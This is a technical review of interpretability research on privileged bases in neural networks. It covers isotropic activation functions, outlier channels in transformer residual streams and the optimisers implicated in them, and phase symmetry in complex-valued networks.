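Bird traces the beams to the gradients. To carry a gradient back to x, backpropagation multiplies it by the activation function's slope. At (3, 0), elementwise tanh passes on a sideways gradient at full strength. At (2.12, 2.12), which is the same distance from the origin, it reduces every gradient to about 6%. The isotropic version reduces a sideways gradient to about a third at both points. So the elementwise network is the only one of the two where a representation's direction affects how easily training can move it sideways. This explains how the axes can affect training, but it doesn't predict where the beams will form.

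### What the pictures can miss

The evidence for these patterns is visual, with no statistical test, and the method can itself create patterns. When Bird applied it to random Gaussian data with randomly chosen axes, faint alignments appeared. Random pixel values between 0 and 1 produced clusters on the diagonals, because such images, treated as vectors, all point in a similar direction. Standardising each pixel removed most of this effect. The beams in the elementwise networks remained but were more diffuse.

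The overlay also counts representations near the axes more often than others. With 18 neurons, a representation along one axis appears in 17 planes, while a representation along the diagonal between two axes appears in only one plane. The number of plotted points in elementwise networks rose from about 2,000 early in training to about 200,000, which Bird takes to mean that the great majority of representations had joined the beams. But if each image near an axis is counted 17 times, about 12,000 images, roughly a fifth of the data, would be enough to produce 200,000 points.

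The bigger problem is that an isotropic network could have tight clusters in arbitrary directions, and the plots would miss most of them. A representation spread evenly over four or more neurons is too far from every plane to appear. A randomly chosen direction in 18 dimensions has at most a one-in-five chance of being close enough to any of the 153 planes, and in 32 dimensions the chance is about one in 500. The experiments are good evidence that clusters along the axes disappear when the axes do, but weaker evidence that the representations become continuous. Showing continuity would require a measurement on the full vectors, such as the distances between neighbouring points.

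### Leaky-ReLU

Tanh levels off for large inputs, which could itself cause clustering. Bird therefore repeated the comparison with Leaky-ReLU, which leaves positive entries unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. The isotropic counterpart multiplies vectors shorter than 1 by 0.01 and subtracts 0.99 from the length of all others. These two functions match less closely than the tanh pair because they differ even on the axes. For example, Leaky-ReLU leaves (3, 0) unchanged, while the isotropic version turns it into (2.01, 0).

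Again, only the elementwise version produced narrow beams, but in the vector before the first activation function they usually formed a single line along a diagonal, with one beam on each side of the origin. Bird attributes this to the fact that Leaky-ReLU allows neurons to swap places but not to change sign, which makes the all-positive and all-negative regions special. But like ReLU, it also allows any neuron to change scale, and doubling one neuron's value turns the diagonal (1, 1) into (2, 1), so the function's symmetries can't single out the diagonal. The beams may instead lie there because the neurons had equal scales at the start of training.

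Another variant separates two things that usually go together: having axes and acting on each entry separately. It measures a vector by its largest absolute entry, max|xᵢ|, instead of its length. Below a threshold t it multiplies the vector by 0.01, and above it

f(x) = x · (1 − 0.99t / max|xᵢ|).

This function never changes a vector's direction, but it isn't isotropic, because rotating a vector can change its largest entry. Like tanh, it is symmetric only under reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs, and it produced beams along the axes, as tanh often did. So a function can cause axis-aligned clusters without being elementwise, as long as it treats the axes differently from other directions.

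### Reconstruction error

If many different images end up in the same narrow beam, the network may lose information it needs to rebuild them. Bird found some support for this in the reconstruction error on unseen images:

| Activation functions | Data | Which version had the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh | CIFAR, standardised pixels | Isotropic, at every width and depth tested |
| Tanh | MNIST, standardised pixels | Isotropic, in all but one set-up |
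| Tanh | CIFAR, raw pixels | Varied |
| Leaky-ReLU | CIFAR, raw and standardised pixels | The best network was always isotropic |

Bird calls these results preliminary. They don't show that the clusters caused the extra error, because the two versions of tanh also differ in how strongly they compress a typical vector. All the networks used the same learning rate, and adding layers often increased the error, which suggests that some of them were hard to train. A more direct test would keep the activation function fixed and check whether the more clustered networks have higher error.

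The results are compatible with Srivastava and colleagues' finding that image classifiers are more accurate when they share certain axes with a reference network. A network whose activation function has axes can benefit from using them well, even if it would have performed better with a different function.

### Neurons without an identity

An isotropic network lets an analyst rotate the coordinates until each neuron connects to just one other. In the 2026 work on "deindividuated" neurons, Bird finds the right rotations with a singular value decomposition of the weight matrix, W₂ = RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations or reflections and Λ has nonzero entries (the singular values) only on its diagonal. Because isotropic functions commute with R and Q, the neighbouring layers can absorb both. Leaving out the biases,

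W₃ f(W₂ f(W₁x)) = (W₃R) f(Λ f(QᵀW₁x)).

The singular values in Λ show how strong the remaining connections are, so the analyst can delete the weakest neurons first.

Bird tested this on photo classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Rewriting a network changed its outputs by less than 0.001%, which is consistent with rounding error. Without retraining, deleting the 50 weakest neurons from a layer changed the outputs by about 4%, and deleting the 75 weakest changed them by about 63%.

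A neuron with no incoming signal can still have a bias b, which affects all the other neurons in the layer because it adds b² to the squared length that the activation function depends on. Bird gives the layer one extra number, the "intrinsic length", to preserve this b² contribution when the neuron is removed.

The coordinates in such a network are arbitrary, but its weight matrices still define particular directions. If a matrix's singular values are all different, its singular vectors are fixed up to sign, and they rotate with the layer. But a layer has more than one such set, because the matrix leading into it gives one basis and the matrix leading out generally gives another. For interpretability, Bird proposes a third basis, from independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary as independently as possible. This basis will almost never coincide with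 the one that simplifies the connections. An isotropic network therefore has several reasonable bases, none of which is canonical.

### Does the activation function create features?

Bird concludes from the experiments that interpretable neurons and at least one form of superposition result from activation functions tied to particular axes, and are not basic properties of neural networks.

The evidence supports half of this claim about interpretable neurons. When the activation function favours no axes, a feature has no reason to line up with a particular coordinate. But an isotropic network may still have features. It might represent dogs along a direction that combines several neurons, just as clearly as another network does with a single neuron. Researchers could test this by searching isotropic networks for the directions that best match labelled concepts, much as Bau and colleagues did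 with the neurons of image classifiers. Bird's plots of isotropic networks show only the shape of the cloud of points, not whether any direction matches a concept.

The case for superposition is weaker. Bird treats beams at odd angles as a sign of it, but the plots don't show how many features a layer stores. In Elhage and colleagues' toy model, where the number of features is known, a two-dimensional hidden layer stores five features even though it has no preferred axes.

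In Bird's autoencoders, the activation function acts directly on the plotted vector, which gives that vector preferred axes. Bird points out that an activation function can also shape the layers before it, and the toy model has a ReLU on its output. But a linear map comes between the toy model's hidden layer and the ReLU, so the hidden layer can rotate freely.

The toy model still needs the output ReLU. An isotropic function in its place would multiply all five outputs by the same number, so every output vector would be a combination of the two columns of Wᵀ and the bias. These three vectors span at most three dimensions, while the five correct outputs, (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on, span five, so no choice of weights could recover all five features. Superposition in the toy model therefore depends on a function with axes at the output, where each axis is a feature, but not on axes in the hidden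 layer. A deeper isotropic decoder might do better. According to Bird, other researchers have proved that networks with one particular isotropic function can approximate a broad range of functions, but there is no such theorem for isotropic functions in general.

All of these autoencoders had at most 32 neurons per hidden layer, partly because wider isotropic layers left too few points to plot. None of the experiments involved a language model, where changing the activation function alone wouldn't give such a clean comparison because Adam, LayerNorm and an output layer with one entry per token also treat some directions differently from others. RMS normalisation has no preferred axes, but if it directly follows an isotropic activation function, it cancels the function's effect, because the function changes only the vector's length and the normalisation resets it. Bird sketches how to apply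 the 2026 method inside attention heads but leaves the residual stream to later work, because every matrix connected to the stream would have to rotate at the same time.

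## Outlier channels in the transformer residual stream

Bird's isotropic experiments left out the residual stream, although its coordinates should matter less than those of any other part of a transformer. With single-scale normalisation, the stream can rotate without changing the model's function, so a feature has no reason to lie along any particular coordinate. A feature in a random direction adds about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of size 100 would typically add about 3 to each.

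Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing in their own model, which had 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had an absolute value above 6 for at least one token in a test batch of about 131,000.

Much larger models have these outlier channels too. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found them in all four open models it examined. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 is large for most tokens, whatever the text. On the first token of a text, coordinates 1423 and 1806 both exceed 1,000. Researchers call extreme values like these, which occur on only a few tokens, "massive activations" to distinguish them from outlier channels, which are large on nearly all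 tokens. One of the four models, Qwen3-Next, had an outlier channel but no massive activations.

### Measuring a preference for axes with kurtosis

Counting values above 6 depends on an arbitrary threshold, so Elhage and colleagues also used kurtosis. They treated the d coordinates of one token's vector as d samples from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The excess kurtosis is

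E[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3.

It is 0 for a Gaussian and positive for a distribution with heavier tails.

The test relies on a standard way of drawing a random direction, which is to sample every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescale the vector to length 1. This works because a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction is unchanged by rotation, so the coordinates of a random direction look like a rescaled Gaussian sample. A token's vector is a sum of features, and a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian. If the features point in independent random directions, the excess kurtosis of the vector's coordinates should therefore be close to 0.

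A single large coordinate can produce a high excess kurtosis. If 1,279 coordinates come from a standard Gaussian and one is 20, the excess kurtosis is about 71. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, at roughly 0.56 each, and the excess kurtosis returns to about 0. The activations of the 200-million-parameter model likewise had very heavy tails in their original coordinates and an excess kurtosis of almost exactly 0 after a random rotation.

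Elhage and colleagues calculated the kurtosis for each token and then averaged the results. Pooling the tokens first can wrongly suggest that some axes are special. If the coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 on half the tokens and 3 on the other half, the pooled values have an excess kurtosis of 1.9 even if no axis is special.

An excess kurtosis of 0 doesn't prove that there is no privileged basis. If each coordinate had its own feature, and the features' values looked like draws from one Gaussian, the basis would be privileged but the excess kurtosis would still be 0. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but expected most features to be sparse, which would produce heavy tails. A wider model can also score higher without having more outlier channels, because kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of coordinates when one coordinate dominates (Kaul, Ma and colleagues,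 2024, *From Attention to Activation*).

### Ruling out normalisation and floating-point precision

LayerNorm was the first suspected cause of outlier channels, because it applies a separate gain to each channel and subtracts the mean. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with root-mean-square normalisation with a single scale. The new model performed equally well, and its activation distribution had, if anything, heavier tails. Outliers can therefore appear without separate gains, although gains might still contribute to them. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues later found similarly that, of the normalisation schemes they compared, the one with no trainable parameters led to the most extreme outliers.

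Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested a different cause, the limited precision of floating-point numbers. A floating-point format keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with their size. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers near 1,000 are 4 apart, so adding 1 to 1,000 gives 1,000. If a feature of size 1,000 has its own coordinate, only that coordinate loses this much precision. If the feature is spread evenly over 1,280 coordinates, each holds about 28, where neighbouring numbers are ⅛ apart, so small features lose some precision in every coordinate. A model might therefore do better if each of its largest features has its own coordinate.

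Rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so the finished model evidently gained nothing from its original axes. But training also involves gradients, which vary widely in size, and rounding them might have pushed the model towards those axes.

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer received Rh instead of the stream's vector h, and the inverse rotation acted on the layer's output before it went back into the stream. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation. The weight matrices could learn to compensate in both cases, so neither model lost any of the functions available to the original. This is where the heavy tails appeared:

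| Model | In the stream | In the vector that a layer receives |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Heavy tails | Heavy tails |
| Shared rotation | Excess kurtosis about 0 | Heavy tails, as in the original model |
| Independent rotations | Excess kurtosis about 0 | Slight tails, mostly in early layers |

Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, so a transformer doesn't need outliers in its stream to train well. The shared rotation is also strong evidence against the precision hypothesis. The outliers appeared in the coordinates of the weight matrices, not in those of the stream, where the model adds the layers' outputs and so combines large and small numbers. The independent rotations gave each layer different axes and nearly removed the outliers. A single layer seems to have only a small effect, and large outliers develop when many layers share the same axes.

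Elhage and colleagues thought the case against floating-point precision as the cause of the outlier channels was strong but not conclusive. The Adam optimizer was the strongest remaining influence they knew of that depended on the coordinate axes, but they did not train a model without it.

### Adam, SGD and Muon under a rotation

Let W be a matrix that writes to the stream, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. Rotating the stream by R turns W into RW and G into RG. If the optimiser's step S also turns into RS, two runs that start from rotated copies of the same weights remain rotated copies of each other, so the choice of axes makes no difference to training.

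Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) passes this test because its step is the gradient G times a learning rate η, so rotating the gradient by R changes the step from ηG to ηRG. Momentum replaces G with a weighted sum of past gradients, which rotates in the same way.

Adam changes each entry of the matrix separately:

Sᵢⱼ = η mᵢⱼ / (√vᵢⱼ + ε),

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its squared entries, and ε is a small constant. The average m rotates with the gradient, but v does not, because squaring entries and then mixing them gives a different result from mixing them and then squaring. This is why Adam's first step for the gradient (3, 1) pointed in different directions before and after a rotation.

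The formula also implies that a larger ε should weaken the effect. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is nearly the same for every entry, and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. He et al. found that a larger ε did reduce outliers, as did a lower learning rate. In a model with 7 billion parameters, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ reduced their outlier measure from over 600 to under 10, on a scale where 1 means no outliers. However, the model also learned much more slowly.

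Muon, a newer optimiser, passes the test, though it is more complex than SGD. It takes the singular value decomposition of the momentum matrix, UΣVᵀ, and replaces every singular value with 1, leaving UVᵀ. After a rotation R, the matrix is (RU)ΣVᵀ and the step is RUVᵀ, so the step rotates too. In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ by repeated matrix multiplication, which also preserves the symmetry. For a matrix with the single column (3, 1), the step is about (0.95, 0.32), which points in the same direction as the gradient.

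This comparison shows which optimisers can introduce a preference for axes, but not why Adam's preference leads to a few enormous coordinates rather than, say, many slightly larger ones. He et al. traced the growth in kurtosis mainly to update terms involving higher powers of the learning rate, which fits their finding that lower learning rates reduce outliers.

### Training without Adam

A direct test compared Adam with SGD in a 12-million-parameter model. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed at about 0 under SGD with momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss, so the comparison was practical only in a very small model.

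The result shows that Adam caused the outliers in that model. A model trained first with Adam and then with SGD might well keep its outlier channels, because SGD treats all directions alike and so doesn't push a large feature off an axis.

Kaul and colleagues separated Adam's choice of axes from its other properties. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, applies Adam to the result, and rotates the step back. It still adapts the step sizes as Adam does, but along random axes. They compared optimisers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, single-scale normalisation and a slightly modified attention function. In the table, perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better:

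| Optimiser | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 137 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (scales steps like Adam, without momentum) | 67.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained eight times as long | 2.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained eight times as long | 0.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 0.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers at almost no cost in perplexity, so adaptive step sizes don't cause outliers when the adaptation ignores the model's coordinates.

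But OrthoAdam worked this well only with the other two changes. When the normalisation had separate gains for each coordinate, excess kurtosis was 378 with OrthoAdam, compared with 227 with ordinary Adam. With single-scale normalisation but ordinary attention, OrthoAdam gave 320.

The attention function matters because it contributes to attention sinks, where many heads put most of their attention on the first token. Softmax makes a head's attention weights over earlier tokens add up to 1, even if none of those tokens is relevant. Kaul and colleagues largely removed the sinks by adding 1 to the denominator of softmax, which lets a head attend to almost nothing.

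They also measured the first token separately, in models of the same size that they trained for longer. With ordinary attention, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam reduced the excess kurtosis from 139 to 17 on later tokens, but only from 512 to 443 on the first token. Combining OrthoAdam with modified attention reduced it to 4 on later tokens and 7 on the first. OrthoAdam thus removed most of the outliers on later tokens, while the massive activations on the first token also depended on attention.

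### Three changes in a larger model

In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could avoid outliers at a more realistic scale. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter model with the Llama architecture and ordinary softmax attention. The Muon optimizer takes a lot of computation to apply to the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token, so in their standard recipe they trained the embeddings with Adam and the rest of the model with Muon.

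They combined this with two further changes. The first was single-scale normalisation. The second was an embedding projection, a learned square matrix between the embeddings and the stream, with another one before the output layer. After training on 100 billion tokens, the models had the following excess kurtosis:

| Optimiser | Optimiser for embeddings | Single-scale normalisation | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis |
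|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | No | No | 1818.56 |
| Muon | Muon | No | No | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | No | No | 1575.12 |
| Muon | Adam | No | Yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | No | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam everywhere reduced the excess kurtosis by 80% but left it far above 0. The remaining outliers may arise because this model still had a separate gain for each coordinate, which breaks the residual stream's rotational symmetry. Switching only the embeddings back to Adam undid most of the improvement. Every token's vector starts as an embedding, so outliers that form in the embeddings reach every later layer.

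The embedding projection addresses this problem much as the rotations in Elhage and colleagues' experiment do. It starts as an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), so Adam trains the embeddings along axes that no longer match the coordinates of the stream. Multiplying the projection into the embeddings after training gives a model with the usual structure.

The experiments don't show that all three changes are always necessary. Park et al. did not report a model with Muon throughout and single-scale normalisation. By the symmetry argument, such a model should have few or no outliers even without a projection, so it would be a useful test of the theory. Park et al. also did not combine Adam with both architectural changes. But Elhage et al. and Kaul et al. both found heavy tails in models with Adam and single-scale normalisation, which suggests that changing the architecture isn't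 enough.

Park and colleagues then trained the full recipe and an Adam model on a trillion tokens each. The full recipe still produced no outliers, and it took only about 2% longer to train. They scored the models on ten benchmarks, before and after rounding the weights and activations to 4 bits:

| Model | Original precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 45.9 | 26.5 |
| Muon with both architectural changes | 44.4 | 35.7 |

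The Adam model was slightly better before rounding. Afterwards, its scores on several multiple-choice tests were close to chance, because outliers make coarse rounding much less accurate.

An optimiser's symmetry doesn't reliably predict the size of the largest values at every point in a model. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimisers and measured the ratio of the largest to the median value in the input to the output layer. Muon gave the lowest ratio, as expected, but Shampoo gave the highest, even though its basic form passes the same rotation test as Muon. Shampoo rescales gradients with whole matrices instead of entry by entry. An optimiser closely related to Shampoo had reduced outliers in experiments by He and colleagues, although they measured outliers throughout the residual stream. In the *Beyond Outliers* models, kurtosis also failed to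 predict accuracy after 4-bit rounding, so the absence of outliers may not fully explain the better 4-bit score of Park and colleagues' model.

### Attention sinks without outliers

Some researchers had proposed that attention sinks cause the outliers. In their account, a head with nothing useful to add to the residual stream must give almost all tokens a weight near zero. It does this by making their scores extremely negative, which requires very large activations.

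Park and colleagues found that their outlier-free model still had attention sinks, even though it had no massive activations, which they defined as values more than six standard deviations from the mean. This is possible because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, the scores (0, −10, −10) and (7, −3, −3) give the same attention, with nearly all of it on the first token. In the model trained with Adam, most tokens had negative scores, and a few coordinates of the queries and keys had very large values. In the outlier-free model, the scores were more balanced and the large values were spread over many coordinates.

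Attention sinks can therefore exist without outliers, but Kaul and colleagues' results for the first token suggest that sinks may still contribute to outliers in models trained in other ways.

### Do outlier channels carry features?

A feature is a property of the input, but outlier channels have large values for almost every input, so their size does not necessarily mean that they represent important features. Kaul and colleagues therefore suspected that the channels are by-products of the optimiser with no meaning of their own. *S2D* (2026) similarly treats the extreme values as mostly unnecessary for the model's function, but does not take this view of the directions in which they lie.

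Qiu and colleagues argue that the outlier channels serve to control the size of all the others. Suppose a vector has 99 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 30. Its root mean square is about 3.2, so normalisation shrinks each ordinary coordinate from 1 to about 0.3. The outlier is still about 9.5, but its learned gain can then shrink it to almost nothing. In one model they examined, an outlier's gain was 0.006, compared with about 1 for typical coordinates. With that gain, the outlier in this example would contribute only about 0.06 to the next layer's input.

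Their training experiments support this explanation. In a 2-billion-parameter model, limiting all values in the stream to 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006, and limiting them to 100 made training fail. Some of this damage came from disrupting attention sinks. In a version with a gate on its attention output, which greatly reduces the sinks, a limit of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Adding a second gate after each normalisation, which gave the model another way to rescale its activations, reduced the largest value from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the loss by 0.006.

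*Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) tests more directly how much an outlier channel reveals about the text. In a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, deleting the largest channel from the input to the attention layers raised perplexity from 15.66 to 448.70, while replacing it with its average over the tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89. The model's performance therefore depends heavily on the channel's average value and much less on how the channel varies from token to token. That variation may still carry some information about the text, but far less than the effect of deleting the channel would suggest.

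These findings are compatible with the evidence that models can work without outliers. Normalisation depends on the length of the whole vector, so a constant of size 30 has the same effect whether it occupies one coordinate or adds 3 to each of 100. A rotation changes which coordinates hold the constant but doesn't remove it. Adam may therefore explain why the constant lies on an axis, while the benefit of rescaling explains why the model has the constant at all. Separate gains for each coordinate would also favour an axis, because a gain can suppress the constant without affecting anything else only if that coordinate holds nothing else.

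A result from He and colleagues fits this explanation. The layers with the most extreme outliers also had the most similar representations across inputs, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in the worst layer. A large constant shared by all inputs would produce this kind of similarity. They also found that the link between similarity and outliers depends on whether the optimiser scales each coordinate separately, as Adam does.

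An analyst who ranks coordinates by size will therefore find the same few channels for almost every text, and learn more about the model's training and normalisation than about the text. Massive activations are slightly more informative because they occur at particular tokens, but these are mostly delimiters or tokens at the start of a text. The paper comparing Adam with SGD in the 12-million-parameter model does mention early evidence that directions found by sparse autoencoders line up with outlier channels, but it gives no figures.

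Heavy tails in a few channels are also weak evidence about the other thousand or so coordinates. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models with a variant of Adam and compared how two of them represented concepts in their earlier layers. After the models were aligned by their output directions, their concept directions were about 90 degrees apart, as expected of unrelated directions in a space this large. In another experiment, Oskin drew a random basis before training and added a loss term that encouraged the earlier layers to vary independently along it. The models adopted this basis and performed as well as they did without the added term.

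## Networks with complex-valued weights

All the networks so far compute with real numbers. Some networks use complex numbers instead, mostly for data that have both a size and an angle, such as radio signals, MRI measurements and quantum wavefunctions. Each hidden unit of such a network holds a complex number

z = x + iy = r·e^(iθ),

where x is the real part, y the imaginary part, r = |z| the magnitude and θ the phase. A computer stores x and y, so an analyst could treat them as two ordinary neurons. This can be a mistake, because in some complex networks the phase has no fixed zero.

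### A complex layer is a restricted real layer

Multiplying z by a complex weight a + ib gives

(a + ib)(x + iy) = (ax − by) + i(bx + ay).

Multiplying a complex activation x + iy by a complex weight a + bi is equivalent to multiplying the real vector (x, y) by a matrix with rows (a, −b) and (b, a). The matrix rotates the vector by the weight's phase and scales it by the weight's magnitude, so it cannot stretch x while leaving y unchanged. For example, the weight 0.6 + 0.8i has magnitude 1 and a phase of about 53 degrees, so it rotates (5, 0) to (3, 4) without changing its length.

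A complex layer is therefore a real layer built from 2×2 blocks of this form, with half as many free parameters as an unrestricted real layer of the same size. *On Complex Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (Guberman, 2016) compared complex and real networks on detecting cells in images. The complex network did about as well as the real one and overfitted much less, but it was harder to train.

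*When do complex-valued neural networks help?* (Kumar, 2026) proves that a real 2×2 matrix has the form with rows (a, −b) and (b, a) exactly when it commutes with every rotation. A matrix of this form is a rotation combined with a scaling, so it commutes with every rotation. Conversely, suppose a matrix W with rows (p, q) and (r, s) commutes with every rotation. Then it commutes with the quarter turn J, which has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). WJ has rows (q, −p) and (s, −r), while JW has rows (−r, −s) and (p, q). These are equal only if s = p and r = −q, so W has the required form.

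Complex weights treat all phases alike, so any fixed reference for phase must come from somewhere else, such as the activation function.

### When the activation function fixes the phase

Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by e^(iφ) turns its value by the angle φ. By the symmetry test, multiplying its outgoing weights by e^(−iφ) undoes this exactly when the activation function σ satisfies

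σ(e^(iφ)z) = e^(iφ)σ(z) for all z.

*RotaTouille* (Gardaa and Blaser, 2025) proves that σ(e^(iφ)z) = e^(iφ)σ(z) holds for every angle φ exactly when σ(z) = g(|z|)z for some function g. Functions of this form satisfy the condition because rotating z doesn't change |z|. Conversely, any nonzero z is the positive number r = |z| rotated by some angle θ, so the condition gives σ(z) = e^(iθ)σ(r) = (σ(r)/r)z, and the factor σ(r)/r depends only on |z|.

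One such function is modReLU, which *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) introduced after a more direct use of ReLU had usually performed poorly:

modReLU(z) = ReLU(|z| + b)·z/|z|,

where b is a learned real number. With b = −1, a magnitude of 6 becomes 5, a magnitude of 0.5 becomes 0, and the phase of any nonzero output is the same as the input's. Another example is tanh(|z|)·z/|z|, which is Bird's isotropic tanh applied to each pair (x, y) separately.

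Split activation functions instead apply a real function to the real part x and the imaginary part y separately. With split tanh, turning the input by 90 degrees turns the output by 90 degrees, because multiplying by i swaps the two parts and flips one sign, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). The same doesn't hold for 45 degrees. Split tanh maps 2 to 0.96. Turning 2 by 45 degrees first gives 1.41 + 1.41i, which split tanh maps to 0.89 + 0.89i, and turning that back gives 1.26 rather than 0.96.

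Rotating the input to split ReLU, usually called CReLU, doesn't always rotate the output by the same angle, even for quarter turns. CReLU leaves i unchanged, but a quarter turn maps i to −1, which CReLU sets to 0. *Theory and Implementation of Complex-Valued Neural Networks* (2023) describes CReLU as probably the most common complex activation function. *Deep Complex Networks* (2017) tested it alongside zReLU, which keeps z if its phase is between 0 and 90 degrees and otherwise outputs 0.

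| Activation function | Output | Changes to a unit that the next layer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| modReLU | ReLU(\|z\| + b)·z/\|z\| | Any turn, any positive rescaling |
| Tanh of the magnitude | tanh(\|z\|)·z/\|z\| | Any turn |
| Siglog | z/(1 + \|z\|) | Any turn |
| Split tanh | tanh(x) + i·tanh(y) | Quarter turns |
| CReLU | ReLU(x) + i·ReLU(y) | Positive rescaling |
| zReLU | z or 0, depending on the phase | Positive rescaling |
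| Complex cardioid | ½(1 + cos θ)·z | Positive rescaling |

Rescaling a modReLU unit also requires rescaling its bias b. With the cardioid activation, phase has a fixed zero, even though the function never changes the phase of a nonzero output. It maps 1 to 1, i to i/2 and −1 to 0, so the fraction of a number it keeps depends on the phase.

None of these functions lets an analyst mix different units. Suppose a change of coordinates combined two of them, so that

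σ(m₁h₁ + m₂h₂) = b₁σ(h₁) + b₂σ(h₂)

with m₁ and m₂ both nonzero. All the functions in the table map 0 to 0, so setting h₂ = 0 gives σ(m₁h₁) = b₁σ(h₁), and the same goes for the second unit. It follows that σ(u + v) = σ(u) + σ(v) for all u and v, which is false for every function in the table, except for modReLU with b = 0, which does nothing. A modReLU layer therefore has a privileged set of units but no privileged axes within each unit.

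Researchers have also studied when two whole networks compute the same function. Nitta (2015) explains in *Complex-Valued Neurocomputing and Singular Points* that, with a split activation function, one of two hidden units is redundant if their incoming weights and biases differ only by one of the quarter turns (a factor of 1, −1, i or −i). Nitta had earlier proved a uniqueness theorem for such networks, and Kobayashi (2015) proved one for networks whose activation functions act on magnitude and phase, in *Uniqueness Theorem of Complex-Valued Neural Networks with Polar-Represented Activation Function*.

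Kumar describes phase symmetry as independent of whether an activation function has a complex derivative, but a nonlinear function with phase symmetry must lack a complex derivative somewhere. A function with a complex derivative everywhere equals a power series c₀ + c₁z + c₂z² + …, and rotating z by φ rotates the n-th power by nφ. The output rotates by φ for every φ only if all terms except c₁z vanish, which makes the function linear. Training doesn't need a complex derivative, because software can differentiate with respect to the real and imaginary parts of z separately.

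### Reading the real and imaginary parts as neurons

Take a modReLU unit with b = −1 that receives 6 on input A and 6i on input B. Its outputs are 5 and 5i. Now multiply its incoming weights and bias by 0.6 + 0.8i and its outgoing weights by 0.6 − 0.8i. The network computes the same function, but the unit's outputs are different:

| Version of the network | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|
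| Original | 5 + 0i | 0 + 5i |
| Turned by 53° | 3 + 4i | −4 + 3i |

In the original, the real part looks like a neuron for A and the imaginary part like a neuron for B. In the turned version, both parts respond to both inputs, so an analyst might call them polysemantic. These descriptions differ because of the turn, not because of any difference in the function. In both versions, the magnitude is 5 for both inputs and the phase increases by 90 degrees from A to B.

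Comparing phases between units takes more care, because each unit can turn by its own angle. Here the second unit turns by −20 degrees:

| Input and version | Phase of unit 1 | Phase of unit 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0° | 20° | −20° |
| B, original | 90° | 50° | 40° |
| A, turned | 53° | 0° | 53° |
| B, turned | 143° | 30° | 113° |

The phase difference between the two units on a single input is arbitrary, so it is meaningless to say that they are in phase on input A. But the change in that difference from A to B is 60 degrees in both versions. An analyst can therefore measure each unit's phase relative to its own phase on a reference input before comparing units. If the network's inputs and outputs are real, even the sign of the 60 degrees is arbitrary, because replacing every weight with its complex conjugate reverses the sign of every phase without changing the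 output.

As with ReLU, the scale of each modReLU unit is arbitrary, so an analyst can compare one unit's magnitudes across inputs but not the magnitudes of different units.

### Where the information lies

Complex data don't always carry useful information in their phase. Kumar tested this by training small complex networks with CReLU and comparing them with real networks that received different versions of the same data: x and y, the phase alone, the magnitude alone, or magnitude and phase as separate inputs. All the data in these tests were synthetic. The table shows the accuracies:

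| Task | Complex network | x and y | Phase | Magnitude and phase | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signals coded by phase (PSK) | 0.821 | 0.728 | 0.735 | – | 0.333 |
| Radio signals coded by phase and magnitude (QAM) | 0.509 | 0.502 | 0.487 | – | 0.524 |
| Both kinds of radio signal | 0.507 | 0.481 | 0.487 | – | 0.365 |
| Momentum of a quantum wavefunction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
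| Phase lag between brain signals | 0.926 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.250 |
| Bursts in brain signals | 0.494 | 0.311 | 0.256 | 0.933 | 0.946 |
| Link between phase and magnitude in brain signals | 0.308 | 0.343 | 0.240 | 0.881 | 0.263 |

The PSK signals have the same magnitude in every class, so the network that received only magnitudes could do no better than chance on them. Magnitude alone was nearly enough to classify the bursts. The last task required both magnitude and phase, and the complex network scored barely above the chance level of 0.25, although its input contained all the information given to the best network. A complex network can therefore fail to learn a simple relation between magnitude and phase that a real network learns when it receives the two separately.

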